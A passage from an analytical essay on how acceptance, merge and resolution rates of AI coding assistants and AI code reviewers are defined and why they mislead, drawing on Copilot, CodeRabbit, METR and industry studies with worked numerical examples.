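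A developer's daily use of an AI tool is weak evidence of how reliable she thinks it is, because a tool that is often wrong can still save her time if she can check its work quickly. Suppose she takes 10 minutes to write a function and 2 minutes to check an AI version, and her check always finds any error. If half of the AI's versions are right, she spends 2 minutes checking every time and 10 minutes writing half the time, an average of 7 minutes. She saves time on average as long as more than one version in five is right.

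The tasks that developers choose fit this explanation. In 2026, 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A developer can usually check familiar code quickly, whereas a mistake in a live system may reach customers before she notices it. Developers can also use a tool without trusting it because their employers press them to or because they want to keep up with colleagues.

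Trust probably still has some effect on use. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a report on a smaller survey, 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. People who trust AI may use it more, regular use may build trust, or both may be true.

Useful evidence might therefore change how much developers use an assistant without changing how much they trust it. If a link cut the check in the example from 2 minutes to 1, the average time would fall from 7 minutes to 6, even if the developer still thought that half of the suggestions were wrong. But this assumes that her check finds every error. With the null check, she would know that she had saved time but not that guests never got their receipts.

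## How to interpret acceptance rates

If a developer accepts the null check and nobody connects it with the missing receipts, the assistant's usage log still records it as an accepted suggestion. Companies can collect these logs without asking developers anything, so the acceptance rate is a convenient measure of an assistant's performance. But the definitions of "shown" and "accepted" depend on the type of suggestion and on who calculates the rate.

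### Completions, review comments and pull requests

GitHub defines the acceptance rate for completions as the percentage of suggestions that users accept. GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) gave a more detailed breakdown in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, which tracked the completions of 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks. They first counted opportunities, the points in the code where the software's rules allowed a completion. They then counted the completions that Copilot showed, those that users accepted, and those still in the file up to ten minutes later. They called a remaining completion "mostly unchanged" if the user had edited less than a third of it.

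| Stage | Average per user | Share of completions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | |
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Completely unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 13% |

The same behaviour therefore gives an acceptance rate of 27% of completions shown or 4% of opportunities. If Copilot had withheld 372 of the completions that the average user rejected, her acceptance rate would have risen from 27% to 34%, although she would have accepted the same code. The code would have been no better, though she might have liked being interrupted less.

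Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could raise the rate more crudely by cutting each completion in half and offering the halves one after the other. A developer who wants the whole completion would then accept twice, while one who rejects the first half may never see the second. Given the figures above, this could raise the acceptance rate to 42%.

Review comments need a different definition because many contain no code to accept. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses an adoption rate, the number of code suggestions adopted divided by the number made. AI reviewers made 88,011 code suggestions in 155,397 review conversations, so this rate leaves out a large share of what they wrote. A resolution rate can include comments without code, but it usually counts a comment as a success when someone closes its thread for any reason.

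For an agent's pull request, acceptance means merging, and the rate depends heavily on which pull requests researchers include. Two analyses started from the same 33,596 pull requests in AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) included all of them and found that projects had merged 43% of Copilot's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only pull requests that were closed, belonged to projects with permissive licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. It found that 68% of Copilot's had been merged.

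Filtering can also lower the rate. Projects merged 71% of the pull requests in the full collection, which covers all five agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and the merge rate among those was 61%.

When testing an evidence display, it makes sense to exclude pull requests that nobody has decided on yet. Excluding those without comments is riskier, because that would leave out reviewers who read the evidence and merged without commenting. But a merge without comments may also mean that nobody read anything. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), agents' pull requests for faster code took a median of 0.03 hours (under two minutes) to merge, compared with 2.65 hours for those written by people. The person using the agent may have inspected the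 change before opening the pull request, but the merge rate doesn't show whether they did.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. According to research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), pull requests are also commonly rejected because a reviewer abandoned them or because they duplicated other work.

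Acceptance rates also depend on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 111 performance fixes by Copilot that people had merged or rejected without writing anything. The merged and rejected fixes changed similar amounts of code, and their descriptions were similar in length and made similar claims. But the merged fixes came from projects that accepted 77% of agents' pull requests, while the rejected ones came from projects that accepted 45%. In this small sample, the project seems to have mattered more than how well the description argued for the fix.

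### Two tools with the same acceptance rate

Even with a fixed definition, the acceptance rate combines decisions about right and wrong suggestions. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right, h the acceptance rate for right suggestions and f the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is then

A = qh + (1 − q)f.

Very different tools can have the same A:

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
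|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions that are right (q) | 80% | 60% |
| Acceptance of right suggestions (h) | 75% | 70% |
| Acceptance of wrong suggestions (f) | 30% | 60% |
| Right suggestions accepted, per 100 shown | 60 | 42 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, per 100 shown | 6 | 24 |
| Overall acceptance rate (A) | 66% | 66% |

One in 11 of the suggestions that developers accept from Tool X is wrong, compared with more than one in three from Tool Y.

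A company cannot tell from the acceptance rate how many wrong suggestions its developers accept, even if it knows how often the tool is right. If 60 of every 100 suggestions from Tool Y are right and developers accept 66, at least 6 of the accepted suggestions must be wrong. As many as 40 could be wrong if developers accept every wrong suggestion and only 26 of the right ones.

The acceptance rate can also change because developers give the tool different work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance changes. At those rates, a team that used an agent equally for both would merge about 70% of its changes. If documentation grew to 80% of the agent's work, the merge rate would rise to 78% without any improvement in the agent or in anyone's judgement.

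### Better evidence can lower the rate

Suppose the makers of Tool Y add evidence beside each suggestion. One version of the display makes mistakes easier to find, while another mainly makes the suggestions look convincing. A decision is correct if it counts as appropriate reliance.

| Display for Tool Y | Right suggestions accepted (h) | Wrong suggestions accepted (f) | Acceptance rate (A) | Correct decisions |
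|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 70% | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| Mistakes easier to find | 75% | 30% | 57% | 73% |
| More convincing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 56% |

If the company went by the acceptance rate, it would release the convincing display and abandon the one that helps.

Let q be the share of suggestions that are correct, h the share of correct suggestions that developers accept, and f the share of wrong suggestions they accept. When a display changes h by Δh and f by Δf, the acceptance rate changes by qΔh + (1 − q)Δf, while the share of correct decisions changes by qΔh − (1 − q)Δf. So when the evidence helps a developer reject a wrong suggestion, her decisions improve but the acceptance rate falls.

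The same display could raise the acceptance rate of a more accurate tool. If 90% of suggestions were right, making mistakes easier to find would increase acceptance from 69% to 70.5%, because most of the effect would be on right suggestions. The company therefore can't tell from the direction of the change in A whether the evidence works, unless it also knows q, h and f.

In an experiment that didn't involve code, Kim and colleagues added sources to their AI's answers. Participants' overall agreement with the AI fell from 72.7% to 70.8%, even though they answered more questions correctly.

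### Acceptance, productivity and completion time

Companies mostly care about acceptance as a sign of something else, usually productivity. To test whether the two are related, Ziegler and colleagues surveyed Copilot users on how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with users' average answers, at 0.24. This is still weak, since it accounts for about 6% of the variation in those averages.

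The share of accepted completions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft to work from can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line. Developers may also remember how often the tool offered something usable more clearly than they remember the corrections. The survey measured how productive people felt, not how fast they worked or whether their code was correct. GitHub's 2023 economic projection, *Sea Change in Software Development*, nevertheless used the acceptance rate as an indicator of productivity.

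*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an experiment two years after the survey, compared acceptance with the time people took. The 243 participants, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and others used one of several models, either for completions or through chat. The table covers the three models that provided completions, but the times combine each model's completion and chat versions.

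| Model | Completions accepted | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |

The model with the lowest acceptance rate seems to have saved almost as much time as the one with the highest, while the model in between saved none. With only three models, this is at most a counterexample to the idea that higher acceptance means more time saved. Even that is tentative, because neither the time saved with CodeLlama-34b nor the difference between the 5% and 9% acceptance rates was statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues also found that participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a completion they had asked for, so a tool could raise its acceptance rate just by waiting for requests.

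These models are obsolete, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that is closer to professional work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, although the developers estimated afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

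Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, but the acceptance rate leaves out much of the time and effort that suggestions took. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything. All the developers reported having to modify AI code, and 56% often needed to make major changes. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues list the tools' low reliability as a likely contributor to the slowdown, but the trial randomized access to AI, not the quality of suggestions, so it can't show how much low reliability contributed.

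The slowdown no longer describes current tools well. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, reported in February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated their own speed-up at a median of three times, but METR has reasons to doubt that figure.

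Faster work by individuals may leave more work for others. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of recent evidence, the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, the gains for individuals had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so AI may not be responsible for all of these changes. Still, a team could accept more suggestions and merge more pull requests while its total workload grew.

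### Edits and survival

Researchers can look beyond the moment of acceptance by checking how much of the code remains. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, completions from the two models that seemed to save time were also more likely to remain in the file up to a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters for a new model, along with a 12% higher acceptance rate.

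Edits are informative but ambiguous. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits and found that developers mostly kept an accepted completion with few changes or deleted it. Of the recorded edits, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted it to the developer's intentions without much change in function. An edit that changes what the code does may correct a mistake or be the next step in the developer's plan.

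An agent's acceptance rate depends on whether the count includes code that the agent itself overwrote. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote in real sessions reached the user's commits, the saved versions of a project. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent does the writing, the figure was 65.0%, or 69.9% if code the agent overwrote is excluded from the total. The 65.0% figure measures how efficiently the agent worked, and the 69.9% figure measures how much of its final output the user kept.

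How long a study tracks changes also matters. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code, after an average of 15 days. A check after ten minutes would miss many of these changes.

Studies of merged code disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as code written by people. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined whether differences in method could explain the disagreement. They followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count by line or by pull request. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under most of these choices.

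For Devin, an agent that works more autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses suggested that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. After the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of 22 analyses showed the difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

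Survival is also a poor measure of correctness. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same projects, found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether an agent's code would be modified than the code itself. The null check could survive for years in a file that developers rarely edit, even as guests go without receipts, and a correct line might last only a week in a file they edit often.

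In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25% read every line before running it, compared with 75% of the developers in METR's 2025 trial. Survey respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (correlation −0.53), though careful readers may differ in other ways too.

### Resolved comments and repaired faults

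A review comment can count as resolved while the fault it describes is still in the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function, `parse_quantity`, that should reject zero and all negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four revisions.

| Revision | Change | Accepts −3? | Accepts 0? | Fault repaired? |
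|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None yet | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Someone reformats the commented line | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | A new check rejects negative numbers | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | The check moves to a helper function that also rejects zero | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | A change to the helper lets zero through again | No | Yes | No |

A tool that marks a comment as resolved once the commented line has changed will do so at revision 1, when the function still behaves exactly as before. A tool that tests the reviewer's example, −3, will mark it as resolved at revision 2, but it does not test zero. Both tools will still count the comment as resolved at revision 4, although the fault has returned.

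Alenezi tested rules for marking review comments as resolved, using artificial revision histories for 441 comments about small Python programs. The histories mixed complete repairs with cosmetic edits, partial repairs and later changes that brought the fault back. Running a full set of tests on each revision showed whether the fault was still there. The fault remained in 631 cases, and the rule based on changed lines had marked 460 of these (72.9%) as resolved.

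The experiment shows how a resolution rate can be wrong, but it does not estimate how often that happens in real projects, because Alenezi wrote the histories and decided how often each kind of change occurred. For example, the latest relevant change was cosmetic in 194 of the 631 cases, and the rule always gets those wrong. The rule is also simpler than GitHub's handling of outdated comments, and it is not the method Copilot uses to resolve comments automatically, which GitHub has not published.

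Better tests reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Rechecking only the reviewer's example after relevant changes still marked 37% of the faulty cases as resolved. With three tests per comment, this fell to 11%, but it was 30% if checking stopped after the first success. Two separately written sets of tests also disagreed in 92 of 1,284 cases, mainly because the comments were ambiguous about what a repair required.

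The null check could close a review comment in the same way. If a reviewer writes "This crashes for guests", the developer can fairly mark the comment as resolved once she adds the check. If a link to `sendInvoice` made her more willing to do so, the resolution rate would rise without any benefit to the guests.

### What a fair test would measure

To test an evidence display fairly, researchers would randomly choose which developers or tasks get the display, and report acceptance separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. In a laboratory, they can include suggestions they know are wrong. With a deployed tool, experts would have to check a random sample of suggestions, including those developers rejected. Checking only accepted code would show how much of it was wrong, but not how many correct suggestions developers had rejected.

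This takes more data than measuring overall acceptance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in f from 60% to 30%, researchers need about 40 wrong suggestions for each display. If the tool is right 90% of the time, that means showing about 400 suggestions with each display. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly ten times as many. Both figures apply only if every decision is independent, so a test in which each developer makes many decisions would need more suggestions.

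Researchers should also record edits and judge the final code. To find out whether developers relied too much on the tool, they may need to test what the developers have learned as well. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance for programming with AI and combines it with people's answers to questions about the code.

To measure how long code survives, researchers would check both groups' code after the same periods and settle the counting rules in advance, since the results for Devin changed with the method. They should count later faults in all of each group's code, including code that developers wrote after rejecting a suggestion. Otherwise, a display that led developers to accept only the easiest suggestions would seem to reduce faults, even if they made as many mistakes in the code they wrote themselves.

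Finally, the test should measure checking time, including time spent by other reviewers and on rejected suggestions. For Tool Y, the display that makes mistakes easier to find prevents 12 wrong acceptances per 100 suggestions. If it adds a minute of checking to every suggestion, it saves time only if those mistakes would have taken more than about 8 minutes each to fix.

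## Which AI review comments developers act on

Nobody appears to have run such a test on AI review comments. But GitHub keeps a public record of which comments developers resolved, and researchers can look for features that those comments share. This method can't show that a feature made developers act, because comments with and without it may concern different problems. But it covers far more decisions by working developers than any of the experiments.

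### Comments that include a ready-made change

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked its thread as resolved or replied that they had dealt with it. But a fault can remain after its thread is marked as resolved, as Alenezi showed, and a developer may also resolve a thread to dismiss the comment, so "useful" here means little more than that somebody dealt with the comment.

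Some comments on GitHub include an inline code suggestion, a small diff that the developer can apply directly. Of the comments with a suggestion, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without. The difference was larger for functional problems, such as missing validation (74% with a suggestion, 61% without), than for maintenance problems, such as naming, documentation and code structure (about 76% with, 69% without).

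The researchers then used a statistical model to adjust for other features of the comments, including length and clarity. In this model, an inline suggestion multiplied the odds of action by 1.62. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a comment with a 64.6% chance of action has odds of 1.82. Multiplying by 1.62 gives odds of 2.95, or a chance of about 75%, so the adjustment made little difference to the gap.

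With a diff, the developer can see exactly what the reviewer is asking for, which makes the comment easier to check. She can also apply the change without writing it, which makes the comment easier to accept. This second advantage is the same whether the change is right or wrong. Cynthia and colleagues did not establish which comments were right, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

Agents can also attach a diff more easily when the problem is small and the fix is obvious. An agent can propose a one-line null check for the crash in `sendReceipt`, but it can't propose a diff for a comment asking whether guests should get a receipt until somebody answers, even though that comment is more valuable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kinds of problems that get diffs.

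In an earlier study with similar results, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools that run on GitHub's automation service. Comments more often led to changes if they were short, contained code, or came from tools that comment on a particular block of changed lines. This fits the maze experiments, in which a highlighted route helped people more than written directions. But the tools used different models and prompts, and one tool, which reviews whole files, wrote 88% of the comments. If that tool was worse for other reasons, commenting on whole files would look less effective too.

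The statistical model by Cynthia and colleagues predicts individual decisions poorly. Given a randomly chosen useful comment and a randomly chosen one that developers did not act on, it scores the useful one higher 58% of the time (an AUC of 0.58), compared with 50% by chance. Whether developers act on a comment must depend a lot on things the model leaves out, such as the project, the people involved and whether the comment was right. Copilot wrote more than 80% of the comments, and the same features predicted little for Cursor and Codex.

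The dates in the data description also contradict each other. The researchers selected projects with at least one pull request after December 2024, but report that they analysed only pull requests created up to December 2023. The second date is probably a slip. Without the correct date, readers cannot tell which versions of the agents wrote the comments or how long developers had to respond.

### Why explanations seem to discourage action

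Almost every comment in the study gave some reason. Cynthia and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons into seven types. A comment might state the benefit of the change, cite a rule such as a naming convention, or give an example such as similar code elsewhere. Many comments did more than one of these.

The statistical model gave mixed evidence on whether explanations put developers off. Having any explanation multiplied the odds that developers acted on a comment by 0.59, but citing a rule multiplied the odds by 1.14, stating a benefit by 1.09 and giving an example by 1.08.

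The 0.59 is for comments with an explanation compared with comments that have none. The 1.14 is for explained comments that cite a rule compared with similar explained comments that don't. Multiplying the two gives 0.68 for a comment that cites a rule compared with one that gives no reason. Even a comment with a rule, a benefit and an example reaches only 0.80, so the model, taken literally, implies that agents should stop giving reasons.

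Developers acted on 84% of the comments that had no explanation, but this doesn't show that leaving out explanations makes developers more likely to act. Only 653 comments, or about 1%, had no explanation. All but 16 of them concerned upkeep, and at least 487 were about documentation, layout or naming. If an agent finds a misspelled word, for example, it can just propose the right spelling. That comment is easy to accept and needs no explanation, so the lack of one may not be why the developer accepted it.

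Splitting the comments into functional problems and upkeep does not solve this. Among functional comments, having an explanation had no significant effect, but only 16 comments lacked one, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect. Among upkeep comments, the odds ratio was still 0.58, but this group mixes spelling corrections with proposals to restructure the code.

The figures for types of explanation are more credible because they rest on much larger groups, but the effects are small. If an explained comment had a 70% chance of action, citing a rule would raise it to about 73%, and citing a benefit or an example would raise it to about 72%. When the researchers analysed comments on upkeep and comments on functional problems separately, rules remained significant only for upkeep, benefits remained significant only for functional problems, and examples were significant for neither.

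The result for examples is the most relevant to retrieved evidence, because a comment that pointed to `sendInvoice` would belong in this category. It is perhaps the closest thing to a field estimate of how a provenance link affects acceptance, but it is weak because the category includes reference examples from outside the project, and the labels are based on the comment's wording, so they don't show whether the example existed or was relevant.

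Developers acted on 69% of comments with one type of explanation, 72% with two, 69% with three and 65% with four or more, so adding more types did not steadily help either. The functional comments they did not act on were also longer, with a median of 634 characters against 480 for the useful ones.

This resembles the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which agreement seemed to fall when the AI's comments came with longer explanations. But their AI was always right, whereas some of the comments on GitHub were certainly wrong. If a longer explanation helped a developer notice that a comment was wrong and ignore it, the explanation would have lowered the usefulness rate even though it helped the developer.

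### Why developers leave comments unresolved

Developers rarely give a reason for ignoring a comment. Of the 15,652 comments that remained unresolved, 1,056 received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions in which the pull request's author replied, and sorted them by what the developer said.

| What the developer's reply indicated | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 |
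| The code was a deliberate design decision | 112 |
| The comment was incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Needed further discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| The drawback was an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| The comment was not worth acting on | 11 |
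| Other | 4 |

In almost a quarter of these discussions, the developer had accepted a comment that GitHub still listed as unresolved. When developers did reject a comment, the most common reason was a deliberate design decision.

Retrieved project evidence could help with some of these refusals. If the tool retrieves the evidence before it writes a comment, it may avoid the mistake. Showing the evidence beside the comment lets the developer judge the comment faster. For design decisions, retrieving it beforehand seems more useful. If a developer deliberately chose to let an error occur and discussed this with her team, a record of that discussion tells her nothing new, but it might have kept the tool from commenting.

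Showing evidence could help developers who know the project less well. In these discussions, 29% of replies from core developers (the most active fifth in each project) cited a deliberate decision, compared with 17% from other developers. The other developers more often objected that the comment was incorrect (19% vs. 11%). One explanation is that newer contributors can spot a factual mistake but don't know why the code is as it is. They might accept a reasonable-looking comment that undoes a colleague's decision, and a link to that decision could prevent this.

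The 12 comments about problems that the code already handled are the clearest case for retrieval. One developer pointed out that the check was "4 lines above". A tool that had to show the surrounding code as evidence might have detected the check, or at least made the mistake obvious. Retrieval could also help with incorrect comments if the mistake concerned something on record, such as whether certain setup steps had ever existed. It would do little for comments that developers postponed, handed to someone else or thought trivial.

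All of this requires somebody to have written the information down. In 64 of the 112 design discussions, the code met a project-specific constraint that the agent could not see. Some of those constraints will be in a specification or an old review, and others will be things people know but never wrote down. If the online shop had a written rule that guests receive receipts, a reviewer that retrieved it might have objected to the null check.

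### What CodeRabbit missed

A second study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), explains in more detail why AI comments are wrong. It covers 31,073 comments that developers had replied to, all made by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3%, and raised the remaining 7.3% with colleagues.

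The rejection figure may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed to act or called in another person. A reply that simply asked CodeRabbit whether it was sure would therefore have counted as a rejection.

Of the rejected comments, 42% were technically valid but clashed with a deliberate trade-off or the developer's preferences. The other 58% were invalid, mostly because they described a problem that did not exist. Lin and colleagues also report what the tool failed to understand for each kind of invalid comment. The breakdown below combines their figures.

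| What CodeRabbit missed or misunderstood | Share of invalid comments |
|---|---|
| The design or behaviour of the system | 39% |
| The code it was reviewing | 35% |
| The project's plans, such as open issues and other pull requests | 14% |
| Code in other files | 12% |

A search of the project could most directly address the problems in the last two rows, which together account for 26% of the invalid comments, or 15% of all rejections. In another 35% of invalid cases, the tool already had the relevant code and misread it. For example, it warned that two names had not been imported, although the developer had removed the function that used them. Whether a search could help with the first row depends on how well the project documents its design.

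CodeRabbit already relies heavily on retrieval. It maps how parts of the code depend on each other, looks up past and open issues, and stores lessons from developers' earlier feedback. It may not have had all these features throughout the two years, but the rejections are a reason not to assume that a tool that searches the project will understand it.

Acceptance of AI review comments rose by about half a percentage point a month. Over the same period, the share of rejections due to invalid comments fell, while the share due to deliberate trade-offs grew. If this continues, knowing what the team wants will matter more, and finding bugs in the code itself will be less of an obstacle.

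### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Several companies have published figures for their own tools, ranging from 7.5% to 84%. Most of the spread could come from differences in what they counted.

At the appliance maker Beko, developers had to label how they had handled each comment before merging. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers labelled 73.8% of the AI reviewer's comments "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't Fix". The "Resolved" rate varied from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

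Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, checks whether the lines a review comment is attached to change in the next commit. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of July 2025, this happened for 38.7% of comments from the company's AI reviewer and 44.45% of comments from human reviewers.

In *iCodeReviewer*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a test at Huawei of an AI reviewer that looks only for security problems. In one production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. Acceptance remained low in a second line, and the researchers think this may be because the software was more complex and specialized.

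Figures from Google and Meta instead measure how often developers apply an AI patch that responds to a human reviewer's comment. The Google figure comes from Frömmgen and colleagues, whom Cynthia and colleagues cite.

| Tool or company | Rate | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex (Cynthia and colleagues) | 73%, 67% and 55% | Someone marks the thread as resolved | All comments by that agent in the sample |
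| CodeRabbit (Lin and colleagues) | 36.4% | The developer's reply accepts the comment, even if she only opens an issue for later | 31,073 comments with a developer's reply |
| Beko (Cihan and colleagues) | 73.8% | The developer labels the comment "Resolved" | 1,408 comments on merged pull requests, leaving out undecided ones |
| Atlassian (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues) | 38.7% | The commented lines change in the next commit | Comments in one week that had passed two automatic filters |
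| Huawei (Peng and colleagues) | 71% to 84% in one production line | Developers accept the comment | Security comments in one week; the number is not given |
| Meta (Maddila and colleagues) | 19.7% | The author applies the AI patch | Human comments that a classifier judged to need a code change |
| Google (cited by Cynthia and colleagues) | 7.5% | The author applies the AI edit | All reviewers' comments |

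CodeRabbit's acceptance rate depends heavily on how unanswered comments are counted. CodeRabbit wrote 332,693 comments in the selected projects, and developers replied to only 9% of them. The share of all comments they accepted could be anywhere from about 3%, if they ignored every comment they didn't reply to, to 94%, if they silently acted on all of those. The replies may be a poor guide to the true figure, because a developer who agrees can just fix the code, while one who disagrees has more reason to write back.

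The numerators also differ. Atlassian's measure may include unrelated edits to the commented lines and miss repairs made elsewhere. Beko's label depends on the developer's honesty, and choosing "Resolved" is an easy way to complete a compulsory form. About 1,040 comments had that label, but the researchers counted only 88 commits between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after it. One commit can address several comments, and the counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests. Still, Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have misused the label.

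Atlassian also selected comments partly by the outcome it then measured. One of its two filters is a model trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments to predict which ones would lead to a code change. Like withholding unwanted completions, this filtering raises the rate of code changes without improving any comment. In the comparison with human reviewers, questions and praise lower the human rate because neither calls for a code change.

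Lin and colleagues tried to build a similar filter for CodeRabbit. Their best model predicted rejections with an F1 score of 76%, a measure that combines the share of rejections it found with how often its predictions of rejection were right. That is only four points above the 72% a filter would score by predicting rejection every time, assuming rejections were as common in the test sample as in the full data.

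Even within one study, the rates may reflect the kinds of problems each tool comments on. Cynthia and colleagues' figures imply that developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional problems and 74% of those about upkeep. Functional defects made up 88% of Cursor's resolved comments but only 18% of Copilot's. Cursor's 67% rate is about what we would expect from a tool that mostly reports functional problems, so its lower rate isn't evidence that its comments are worse. A team that wants to catch bugs might reasonably prefer Cursor.

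High acceptance does not imply faster work either. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the AI reviewer, although it fell in one of the three projects. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

### Changing the evidence but not the model

No published field study appears to have varied the evidence shown beside a review comment, kept the model the same and measured what developers accepted. The closest deployments each also changed something besides the evidence, or measured something other than acceptance.

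Peng and colleagues compared acceptance before and after they replaced the old review tool in the first production line at Huawei. It rose from about 49% to 84% for C and C++ and from about 39% to 71% for Java. The new comments gave the category, location and description of each security problem, which may have made them easier to check. But the new tool also found different problems. It first analyses the code to determine which kinds of fault are possible, then uses a model to check only for those, and fewer false alarms could explain the whole improvement.

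Maddila and colleagues twice improved the model behind Meta's AI patches, and the share of patches that code authors applied rose. To test whether evidence affects acceptance, a study would need to keep the model the same and vary the evidence shown. Their two randomized trials kept the model the same, but they measured reviewing time, and the control groups saw no patches to accept.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues kept the model fixed and removed parts of its input one at a time, including the pull request description and the linked Jira issue. The company's review guidelines helped most. The test was offline and scored the AI's comments by how closely they matched human ones. It also varied only the model's input, so it did not test the effect of showing evidence to developers.

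A company with a popular review tool could run such a test fairly easily by generating each comment as usual, then randomly showing or hiding the inline suggestion, the cited rule or the link to similar code. If every decision were independent, about 270 comments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap for inline suggestions. An effect as small as that of citing a rule would require more than 4,000 comments in each group, less than a tenth of the Copilot comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected. The company would also need to know which comments were right.

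## Does the cited source support the suggestion?

A trial comparing suggestions with and without links would be hard to interpret if many of the links were bad. Evidence can improve a developer's judgement only if it is relevant to the suggestion, but a poor link looks much like a good one until someone opens it, and few people do. Even random links seemed to raise chatbot users' trust slightly. It therefore matters how often AI tools give sound rationales and links that support their suggestions.

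### From a review comment to a rule

Several companies now turn past review comments into rules for AI reviewers. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Kleene, a system they built and run at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Developers run Kleene on their own code before opening a pull request. When a comment is based on one of the rules, the comment cites that rule.

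Kleene creates rules from old comments that seem useful beyond the original change. It hides the human comment and has a model review the original change up to three times. If the model never raises the issue in the comment, Kleene drafts a rule. It rewrites the draft until a reviewer, given the rule, comments on both the original change and an invented example, and it keeps the most general wording that works for both. Kleene never tests whether the reviewer avoids commenting when the rule does not apply.

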